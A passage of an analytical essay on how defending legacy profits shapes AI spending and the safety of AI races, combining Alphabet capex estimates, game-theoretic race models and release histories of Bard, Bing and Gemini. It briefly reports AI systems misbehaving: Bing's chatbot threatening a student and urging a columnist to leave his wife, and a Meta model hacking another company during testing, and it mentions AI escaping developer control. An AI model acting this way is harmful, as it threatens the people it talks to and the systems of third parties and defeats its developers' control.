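Google can also lose many queries to chatbots without losing much profit. An analyst on Alphabet's April call said that Google had historically shown ads on only about 20% of queries. Google loses very little when someone asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, but it may lose several dollars when someone asks for a hotel in Rome. In 2025, OpenAI researchers and academic economists classified a large sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that requests for information had grown from 14% to 24% of messages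 in a year, but that only about 2% of messages were about products to buy. The threat to Google's profit will grow if people start to shop through chatbots.

Judge Amit Mehta also considered how serious the threat is in the US search case against Google. He found that Google handled about 90% of US queries, but when he chose the remedies in September 2025, he wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He found that AI companies had the money and technology to compete with Google in a way that traditional search engines had not for many years. This was one reason he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He let Google keep paying for placement on phones and browsers, but banned exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

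The ruling is better evidence than an earnings call, because Judge Mehta had heard witnesses from both sides and seen internal documents. But he was predicting what AI companies might do, and he did not find that chatbots had already replaced search engines. He also had to decide how cautious a court should be in a changing market, which is different from estimating how much profit Google will lose.

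The remedies may have made AI more important to Google's defence. If Google can no longer buy exclusive placement and must help some rivals improve their results, it has to rely more on having the product people prefer. It could then shift some of the money and effort it once put into contracts to AI Mode and Gemini.

### An illustrative range for Alphabet

A rough calculation can show which assumptions matter most, but it is only illustrative because Alphabet doesn't publish the most important inputs.

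The first assumption is the share of capex that serves outside customers. Ashkenazi said in February that Google Cloud would get just over half of the company's machine-learning computing power in 2026. Its share of capex may differ, because capex also pays for land, buildings and ordinary servers. Google Cloud may also get a disproportionate share of new equipment, since it is growing much faster than the company's other businesses. The calculation uses a middle value of 55%. A share of 70% would make sense if cloud customers should bear part of the cost of training Gemini, and 40% would make sense if much of the new equipment is for Google's own products.

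The second assumption is how much search profit is at risk. Alphabet doesn't report profit for search alone, but Google Services had operating income of $39.2 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion in the third quarter. If search earned the same margin as the rest of that division, it made about $26 billion that quarter, or roughly $100 billion a year. The calculation uses three cases, in which Google could lose 10%, 25% or 50% of this profit if it stopped investing in AI for its own products.

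Even if search were completely safe, those products would also bring in some new profit, for example from additional queries and Gemini subscriptions. If that new profit is $25 billion a year and $25 billion of existing profit is at risk, half the reason for investing in Google's own products is defensive. This is the same division of motives as in Moresi and Schwartz's formula.

Turning a share of the motive into a share of the spending requires one more assumption, which is that each doubling of the budget brings the same additional benefit. The best budget is then proportional to the profit at stake, so a Google with half as much at stake would spend half as much on its own products. The defensive share of total capex is:

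(1 − share for outside customers) × profit at risk / (profit at risk + new profit)

If 55% of capex serves outside customers and $25 billion is at risk, this gives 0.45 × 25/50, or 22.5%. The table shows the results for the other combinations.

| Search profit at risk | 40% of capex serves outside customers | 55% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| 25% | 30% | 23% | 15% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

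Of Alphabet's 2026 capex of about $200 billion, between $17 billion and $80 billion would be defensive, with a middle estimate of about $45 billion. Raising the share that serves outside customers from 40% to 70% halves the defensive share in every row. Raising the profit at risk from 10% to 50% more than doubles the defensive share in every column, although each further rise in risk adds less.

The estimate of new profit matters nearly as much. The middle figure falls from 23% to 15% if AI would bring Google's own products $50 billion a year instead of $25 billion, and rises to 32% if it would bring only $10 billion. An optimist about AI should therefore think less of the spending is defensive than a pessimist does, even if they agree about the danger to search.

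The assumption about the budget could also be badly wrong. A frontier model may be worth having only above some minimum level of spending. If the new profit alone justified that minimum, little or none of the spending would be defensive. If it didn't, nearly all the capex for Google's own products could be defensive, which is 45% of the total if outside customers account for 55%. The calculation also leaves out threats to YouTube, Android and Google's office software, and including them would raise the defensive share.

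Alphabet's range does not apply to the other incumbents. Amazon sells more of its computing to outside customers and has less legacy profit under threat, so its defensive share is probably lower. Meta had almost no outside customers for its computing in 2025. If the profit it stood to lose by neglecting AI equaled the new profit it expected from AI, its defensive share under the formula would be 50%.

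### What the challengers spend

OpenAI and Anthropic have no legacy profit to protect, so their heavy spending is not defensive in the sense used here. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Its actual spending is still well below that average. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft about $40 billion a year, nearly as much as the middle estimate of Alphabet's defensive capex. It also buys computing from other companies.

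Adding these sums to the incumbents' capex would count some spending twice. When OpenAI rents a server from Microsoft, Microsoft's capex already includes that server, and the rent helps pay for it. Much of what the incumbents build for outside customers is therefore for the challengers.

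## Whether defending old profits makes a race more dangerous

An incumbent will usually develop AI faster when its old business is under threat than when that business is secure. It may still go more slowly than a challenger, because it has more to lose in a disaster. Comparing the threatened incumbent with the same firm under no threat shows what the defensive motive adds to the race, but whether the race would be safer without incumbents depends on how they compare with challengers.

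Five models of AI races that can end in disaster help explain whether defending old profits makes a race more dangerous, although none was designed to study incumbents. In four of them, the firms are identical apart from luck, and no firm has an old business that a rival could take. The fifth is about how many firms are racing and how much each can spend. Adding an old business to these models takes only a little arithmetic and changes some of their conclusions.

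### What a firm loses by losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

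Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, but its AI also becomes one point more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the cut gains the team s points of expected value. It also loses the team 0.5 points, because the team has a half chance of winning and facing the added risk. The team therefore keeps cutting until s falls to 0.5. Both teams choose this level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

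In general, s = μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, the risk is 80%. If μ were 2, two teams would take no risk, because differences in capability would matter more and they would gain less by cutting safety.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ equal to 2, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. AI companies know a good deal about one another from test results and released models, so they are closer to the more dangerous cases.

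Legacy profit enters this model through e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because it also cares about the wider economy, which a disaster would damage. An incumbent has a more direct reason for this preference, because part of its old business would survive a rival's victory.

Suppose the new market and the incumbent's old business are each worth 100. The incumbent keeps 90 of its old business if it wins and 50 if it loses, so winning is worth 190, losing 50 and a disaster nothing. Losing leaves it 140 worse off than winning, and a disaster leaves it 190 worse off, so its e is 140/190, or about 0.74. A challenger gets nothing from either losing or a disaster, so its e is 1. If the incumbent's old business were secure and it kept 90 either way, its e would be 100/190, or about 0.53.

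The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formula for races between two firms of the same kind, where μ equals 1 and neither firm has information about capabilities.

| Two competing firms | Enmity (e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers | 1 | 50% |
| Incumbents that keep 90 by winning and 50 by losing | 0.74 | 32% |
| Incumbents that keep 90 either way | 0.53 | 5% |

The threat to the old business raises the risk from 5% to 32%, but a race between two challengers is the most dangerous of the three.

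If the firms know each other's capabilities, the follower gives up when the leader's safety level is no higher than the leader's lead divided by the follower's e. A lower e therefore lets the leader be safer. A leader ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 against a challenger, or up to about 0.41 against the threatened incumbent in the table. So if OpenAI were in front, it could be more careful with Google behind it than with another challenger behind it, provided Google expected to keep a good part of its search business after losing.

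### More firms and more money

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

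If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

In this model, extra money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, a richer firm can afford more safety as well as more speed, and the AGI it builds is less likely to cause a disaster. With many firms, the extra money makes AGI more dangerous.

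Alphabet's search profits help pay for both researchers and safety tests, so in a race with few firms those profits could make its AI safer. The motive to defend them, however, affects how Alphabet wants to divide the money. A rival that took Alphabet's search profits would give it a reason to hurry and leave it less to spend on safety.

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that laboratories race harder when there are more of them. With two laboratories, each devotes 11% of its computing power to research on more capable AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four, research reaches the model's limit of 95%, and the risk is 81%. These calculations assume that the industry's total danger at any given research level does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each additional laboratory brought its own danger,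 each might do less research as the number grew, but the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can make the race safer by committing to go more slowly, as long as its rivals believe it. The rivals then slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how much they already have. Suppose one of three laboratories slows down slightly from their shared pace. The other two also slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each laboratory would keep regardless of who won, and speed up if it is less.

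A laboratory with little besides the prize can relax when a rival drops back, because it is already more likely to win. This effect is weaker for a laboratory with a large, secure business, because losing the race would take a smaller share of its wealth. It responds more to the fact that a little extra speed improves its odds more in a race between two, which is closer than a race among three. Restraint by one rich incumbent could therefore make other rich incumbents go slightly faster.

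### Launching before the tests are finished

A firm can also take risks by releasing a finished product too soon. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can either launch immediately or test for a period and then decide whether to launch. A firm that launches a dangerous product pays damages and withdraws the product. The firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival launches later.

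Suppose each firm's product has a 55% chance of being dangerous. A safe product earns 1 a year if it has the market to itself, a dangerous one costs 1 in damages, and a year of testing always reveals which it is. Launching without the test loses 0.10 on average in the first year and reveals nothing that the test wouldn't, so together the firms would do best to wait.

Now suppose a firm that launches a year early keeps 80% of the market instead of half. This advantage is worth 0.3 a year, but only if both products are safe, since otherwise there is no competition to win. If the safety of each product is independent of the other's, the chance that both are safe is about 20%, and the head start is worth about 0.06 on average. That is less than the loss of 0.10, so neither firm would launch alone. But if a firm expects its rival to launch, it loses only 0.05 by launching at the same time, because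 the two share the market and therefore the loss, so it launches to avoid falling behind. Both firms may release untested products only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

If the two products use the same methods, they may both be safe or both be dangerous. The chance that both are safe rises to 45%, which makes the head start worth 0.135, more than the loss of 0.10. Each firm therefore launches without testing, regardless of what it expects the other to do. This case is the more realistic one because companies build and train leading AI models in similar ways.

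An incumbent might behave differently if a dangerous product would also drive away some of its old customers. If this raised its loss from a failure to 1.2, up from 1, launching without testing would leave it 0.21 worse off on average, so it would no longer do so alone. It would still launch untested if it expected its rival to, because sharing the market would cut the loss to about 0.105, less than the 0.135 it would gain by not falling behind. If the rival's head start would also take old customers, the incumbent would have even more reason to follow. In this example, having an old business makes a firm less likely to launch untested first but does not stop it from following a rival.

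Firms can also be too slow. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both dangerous, with a 63% chance that they are dangerous, and the test misses a quarter of dangerous products. The two firms would earn 0.11 in total by launching at once and 0.09 by testing first, because a real launch reveals more than the test. But a firm would earn only 0.04 by launching alone, compared with 0.05 if both waited. Each firm would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe, so neither launches.

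All these results assume that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### When everyone shares the disaster

A large old business makes a firm cautious only if caution protects that business. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied a race in which caution does not protect it. The two competitors can be companies or countries, and the first to deploy AGI takes most of the benefit. If its AGI goes wrong, both suffer the same loss.

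Suppose a successful AGI is worth 50, of which the leader gets 90% and the follower 10%. Deploying it costs the leader 20, and it has an 80% chance of working safely. If there is a disaster, each competitor loses 100.

- Leader: 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 100 − 20 = −4
- Follower: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16

A firm that deploys first loses 4 on average and one that follows loses 16, so a firm that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first. If a disaster cost each firm 1,000, the leader would lose 184 on average and the follower 196. Leading would still be better by 12, because the expected cost of a disaster is the same for both.

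Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. In this example, a firm prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than about 31. But deploying brings an expected gain only if AGI is worth more than about 56 when a disaster would cause a loss of 100, or more than about 306 when the loss would be 1,000.

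An incumbent's old business would give it even more reason to lead. Suppose that if AGI works, the incumbent keeps 90 of its old profit by leading and 50 by following. With a 0.8 chance that AGI works, the difference of 40 adds 0.8 × 40, or 32, to the advantage of leading. A disaster would destroy the whole old business no matter who caused it, so the incumbent can't use that loss as a reason to wait.

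The result depends on the assumption that if one competitor doesn't deploy, the other will do so immediately, with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 4. Tan argues that this option disappears once a race is under way, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can decide to stop. Tan also cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two competitors can cooperate if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of being first.

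The cancellation also fails if the firm that caused the disaster has to pay for it. Suppose the leader would owe another 100 in damages, which adds 20 to its expected loss. The firm would then expect to lose 24 by leading and 16 by following, so it would wait. But a start-up with only 20 in assets couldn't pay more than that, so its expected loss would rise by only 4, to 8, and it would still deploy. An incumbent's wealth therefore encourages much more caution about accidents for which courts and customers would hold it responsible than about a disaster that would ruin every company.

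A firm's incentive to prevent everyday AI mistakes depends on its place in the industry as well as its wealth. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which leaves out catastrophes, companies that sell AI products bear the cost when those products give bad advice or offensive answers. A company that only supplies the underlying model bears none of this cost directly and may spend too little on safety. Google both builds Gemini and uses it in its own search engine, so it has more reason to prevent such mistakes than if it only sold the model to others.

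Tan describes another reason to race, which applies to challengers as much as to incumbents. If a company thinks its own AGI would have an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's only 70%, it believes that going first would lower the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which began as challengers.

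### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Gan tries to measure how much each motive adds to the speed of the race. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. If they instead followed a common rule that maximized their joint profit, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

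Gan asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, a month's delay has to reduce the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving the profits later. (The total hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period.) A laboratory deciding for itself demands a reduction of about 8.3 points:

- 0.25 points because it wants its profits sooner.
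- 0.50 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points because delay makes it less likely to win the prize.

The contest for the prize appears to account for nearly all the hurry, but this depends partly on how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The result also depends on the order in which Gan removes the motives. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already count all the danger they create, removing the contest eliminates only the remaining 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that risk is below about 12%, no contest is strong enough to produce the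 assumed level of research.

Each laboratory in Gan's model also has a business that it keeps no matter who wins the race but loses in a catastrophe. This business is the closest thing to legacy profit in any of the models. The race is safer when the business is larger. The risk of catastrophe falls from 81% when the business is worth a ninth of the prize to 75% when it is worth a third, and to 49% when it is worth as much as the prize.

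But incumbents worry that a rival could take their old business. Gan does not consider this case, although the same equations cover it. Suppose each laboratory's business is worth 100, the prize is also worth 100, and a laboratory that loses the race also loses half its business. Each laboratory then keeps 50 whatever happens and races for the other 150, which is the prize plus the threatened half of its business. The prize is effectively three times the secure business, as in Gan's original case, so the risk rises from 49% back to 75%. In this model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', old businesses make the race safer, but the threat to them removes much of that benefit.

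### An incumbent with more at stake can also spend more

Neither Gan's model nor Armstrong and colleagues' model includes the extra money a firm must spend to go faster. In practice, an incumbent with more to gain from winning can justify buying more chips and hiring more researchers. The following illustration adds this cost. It is not taken from the published models, and its numbers are invented.

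An incumbent with a legacy profit of R chooses how fast to develop AI. It keeps a share k of R if it wins and a smaller share m if it loses. Its chance of winning is p, and the winner also gets a prize of V. The chance of a disaster is q, and a disaster leaves the incumbent with nothing. Its expected payoff is:

(1 − q) × [mR + p × (V + (k − m)R)] − the cost of speed

Going faster raises both p and q. Let p′ and q′ be the amounts by which they rise for each extra unit of speed. A larger legacy profit makes the incumbent go faster only if:

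(1 − q) × p′ × (k − m) > q′ × [m + p × (k − m)]

The left side is the share of its old profit that the incumbent expects to save by improving its chance of winning, and the right side is the share it expects to lose by making a disaster more likely.

Suppose the incumbent has an even chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 10%. Each extra unit of speed adds 0.25 to the chance of winning and 0.05 to the chance of disaster, and the incumbent keeps 90% of its old profit if it wins. If it would keep only 50% by losing, the expected gain from a better chance of winning is 0.09 of its old profit per unit of speed, and the expected loss from a higher chance of disaster is 0.035, so its old business makes it go faster. If it would keep 80%, the gain is 0.0225 and the loss is 0.0425, so its old business makes it go more slowly. The gain and loss are equal if it would keep 72%.

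The next table shows what an extra unit of speed is worth to different firms, before subtracting its cost, when the prize and the old business are each worth 100.

| Firm | Value of an extra unit of speed |
|---|---|
| Challenger | 20 |
| Incumbent that keeps 90 either way | 15.5 |
| Incumbent that keeps 90 by winning and 80 by losing | 18 |
| Incumbent that keeps 90 by winning and 50 by losing | 25.5 |

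A threat to its old business always makes the incumbent move faster than it would if that business were secure. The incumbent is still slower than the challenger when the threat is small, but faster when the threat is large.

The incumbent can overtake the challenger only because money limits how fast they go. If speed cost nothing, the challenger would speed up until the extra chance of winning was no longer worth the extra risk of disaster. At that speed, the incumbent would gain nothing more from racing either, but it would also be risking the part of its old business that it would keep if it lost the race, so it would choose to go more slowly. Defensive investment is therefore most dangerous when companies want to go faster and are held back only by a lack of chips, power or staff. This describes Alphabet, whose chief executive has complained of shortages of chips and power, but not staff.

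The replacement effect has the opposite influence, because it leaves the incumbent with less of its old profit even when it wins. Suppose the incumbent would keep 60% of that profit by winning, instead of 90%, and 50% by losing. The left side of the condition is then 0.0225 and the right side is 0.0275, so the old business slows the incumbent down.

Businesses that AI doesn't threaten also slow the incumbent, as in the earlier example based on Davies's figures. Here, every 100 of profit that a rival could halve adds 5.5 to the value of speed, and every 100 of unthreatened profit subtracts 5. If the unthreatened businesses earn more than 1.1 times as much profit as the threatened one, the incumbent moves more slowly than a challenger.

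The earlier estimate of Alphabet's defensive spending considered losses of 10%, 25% and 50% of its search profit. With the numbers used here, only the 50% loss would make search a reason for Alphabet to go faster than a challenger. Those losses assumed that Alphabet stopped investing in AI for its own products altogether, and it should lose less by coming second in the race. But managers act on what they fear, and Google's managers greatly overestimated the danger from Facebook when they built Google+.

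### Rivals, outsiders and the value of waiting

The illustration holds the rival's speed fixed and ignores the possibility that the rival would cause the same disaster if the incumbent slowed down. Suppose this happened half the time, so that each unit of speed the incumbent gave up reduced the chance of disaster by only 0.025. The incumbent that would keep 80% if it lost would then go faster than a challenger instead of more slowly. If the incumbent's speed made no difference to the chance of disaster, any threat to its old business would make it speed up, as in Tan's model.

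A firm that speeds up may also prompt its rival to do the same, as tended to happen between players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Players often chose unsafe moves even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%, which suggests that people in a race may respond less to their own risk than assumed in the illustration.

The incumbent in the illustration also ignores harm to everyone else. Two firms could value an extra unit of speed equally but differ greatly in how much damage they might do to the public. Choi and colleagues calculate what share of the damage a single firm would have to pay for in order to choose the launch date that is best for society. If a safe product brings customers benefits worth twice the firm's profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm it causes, because it receives a third of the total benefit. Making it pay for all the harm would make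 it too cautious. If it paid for much less than a third, it would launch too early even without rivals.

Finally, the illustration assigns no value to waiting itself, although researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. But waiting can also prolong the danger from systems already in use. And if safety research achieved nothing, Gan's laboratories would have no reason to slow down.

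If speed were more dangerous because it left less time for research, the incumbent would speed up only under a greater threat to its old business. If an extra unit of speed added 0.1 to the chance of disaster instead of 0.05, the old business would make the incumbent go faster only if losing the race would leave it with less than about 57% of its old profit. At 0.2, the limit would be about 35%, and even an incumbent that would keep only half its old profit after losing would go more slowly than a challenger.

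## What release decisions show about speed and care

A firm with an established business has reason to hurry if rivals pose a large threat to that business, and reason to hold back if the threat is small. Google has been in both positions. Until late 2022, few people expected a chatbot to take business from its search engine, but soon afterwards many did. Comparing Google before and after ChatGPT avoids some of the problems of comparing different firms, because the company's size and top managers changed little in those months.

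### The chatbot Google kept back

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Its researchers, including Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, described a program called Meena in January 2020 and then developed it into LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to let the public try it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives repeatedly refused, saying the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. In August 2022 Google opened a test app that let selected people have narrowly limited conversations with LaMDA, for example about dogs.

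Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed its chance. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more harm to its reputation. One would expect this caution from a firm with a lot to lose. The replacement effect would have led to the same decision, because a chatbot's answer left no obvious place for advertisements. No published document shows that managers considered the lost advertising at the time, but they probably wouldn't have given that as their reason.

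Neither explanation fully fits other companies' decisions in 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model that spring and, by its own account, kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, although it had no existing business to protect. Meta had a very large existing business, yet it opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August. In November it released Galactica, a model for writing scientific text, and withdrew it after three days because it made up facts. Chatbots competed less directly with Facebook posts than with search results, so the replacement effect may have been weaker for Meta than for Google.

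### The emergency response

Google's managers declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch, as Ramzanali and Thayer recount in an article calling for the company's break-up. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. The presentation is the best evidence that competition made Google less careful, because it shows that the company planned to change its own standard within weeks of a rival's launch.

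Google announced its Bard chatbot on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had been holding back. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, though investors were probably reacting to Microsoft's launch as well as to the mistake.

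The public could join a waiting list for Bard from 21 March. The following month, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led a team reviewing AI products, had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. Gennai replied that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

Google was much slower to change its search engine. It began testing AI answers in search with volunteers in May 2023 and waited a year before showing them to all American users. Even then, people quickly found AI Overviews recommending glue to keep cheese on a pizza. By May 2026, according to Ramzanali and Thayer, more than 43% of Google searches returned an AI Overview. As the replacement effect would predict, Google rushed out a separate product that earned nothing but was slow to change the page that earned most of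 its money. Concern about the accuracy of a service that billions of people use could also explain this pattern.

ChatGPT gave Google a defensive motive by threatening its search profits, but it also showed that people wanted chatbots and would forgive their mistakes. Anthropic had no profits from an older business to protect, yet it also went from holding back to launching in the same few months. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, a week before Bard, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Protecting search may explain why Google announced Bard in such a rush, but it isn't needed to explain why Google released a chatbot at all.

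### Microsoft's attack on search

Microsoft presented the new Bing, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft was then earning about $12 billion a year from search and news advertising, compared with Google's $162 billion from search. Microsoft valued each percentage point of the search advertising market at $2 billion a year. Nadella told the Financial Times that search would become permanently less profitable. This hardly mattered to Microsoft, because any new search revenue was extra, but Google had to defend all of its existing search revenue.

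Microsoft was a challenger in search and took risks accordingly. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing an early version of the model into Bing. Within days of the release, the chatbot had produced threats against a student and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. That quick correction fits the assumption by Choi and colleagues that a firm can withdraw a product before it does much further harm.

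Microsoft also had profits from Windows and Office, which a search chatbot did not threaten. In the earlier illustration, such profits made a firm more careful. Microsoft still launched early, probably because a rude chatbot could embarrass the company but was unlikely to drive away many Office customers. It had survived a worse embarrassment in 2016, when it withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

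Bing's share of searches barely rose over the following year, but its launch put more pressure on Google. Google's search profits had given Microsoft a reason to attack as well as giving Google a reason to defend itself. Microsoft's spending on Bing was not defensive, but Microsoft would have had less reason to hurry if Google had earned less from search.

### Gemini's missing safety report

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025. It published the model card, a document describing a model's limits and safety tests, 22 days later, on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the short document a sign of a race to the bottom. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it had tested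 the model before releasing it, and that it publishes fuller documentation once a model is generally available.

Google's late publication shows that managers were unwilling to delay a launch for a document that would have taken little time to finish, though it doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. OpenAI did something similar that April when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google's lapse is therefore poor evidence of a specifically defensive motive.

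Google published a safety report more quickly for its next major model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, the same month as the model. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and harmful manipulation, along with an exploratory approach to models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### A late model and a staged release

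In May 2026 Sundar Pichai said that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. It was still not out by mid-July because Google was trying to improve the model's coding ability, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report based on accounts from ten current and former employees. Google had changed the model's training data in late June, but the results were disappointing. Some staff worried because OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing better models.

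Nothing in these reports suggests that Google delayed the model mainly for safety. The delay was closer to the choice Dutta and colleagues model, in which a firm launches later with a better product. Another summary of the Bloomberg report, 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), adds that Google has to consult several layers of management and fit each model into Search, Maps and YouTube, which can also delay a release. A large established business can therefore slow a company's releases without making the company more careful.

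Alphabet's shares fell by about 3% after the Bloomberg report on the delay. Investors had also sold the shares in 2023, after Google gave a wrong answer. On an earnings call the week after the Bloomberg report, analysts pressed Pichai about the delay. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* reports that he acknowledged a weakness in coding and said future models would arrive almost monthly.

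Google released its next flagship model in stages. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model would be available soon. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that trusted cybersecurity specialists got it first and that paying developers and subscribers would be next. General release followed on 13 October. This order gives defenders a short head start over attackers and delays Google's wider sales by only about two weeks.

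Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers misuse, loss of human control and tests by outside organisations, and concludes that Argon does not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end, although it automates parts of the work. It also assesses the model against "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025) added to its safety framework in April 2026 to supplement the thresholds for severe risk.

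On the day of Gemini 4 Argon's general release, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The public had waited 22 days for a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Argon's release looks more careful than Bard's, though Google was arguably under greater pressure in 2026 than in early 2023. This suggests that more pressure does not always mean less care. But by 2026 Google's staff had three more years of experience, models had become more dangerous, and governments had begun to intervene, which may explain the greater care.

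### Meta's rush to catch up

Meta has been releasing models at about the monthly pace Pichai promised. It released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, days after news that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Chan and Ortutay quote Anthony Aguirre asking what made Meta think anyone could control something much more capable. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI.

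Meta kept releasing models after the hacking incident. This is weak evidence of recklessness, because Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer and the model involved in the incident may have been very different. It is also unclear whether Meta was defending its advertising business. Meta had fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to take more risks when they were behind, even though they had no existing business to defend.

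Open release adds risk because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models did worst in a December comparison of how leading models behave when acting on their own. Meta keeps its most capable models closed, which protects its sales and limits this risk. Its release decisions alone can't show which reason matters more.

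### Challengers loosen their promises

If companies rushed mainly to defend old profits, those without any should have kept their safety promises better. In April 2025 OpenAI, which had no such profits to defend, added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The clause lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

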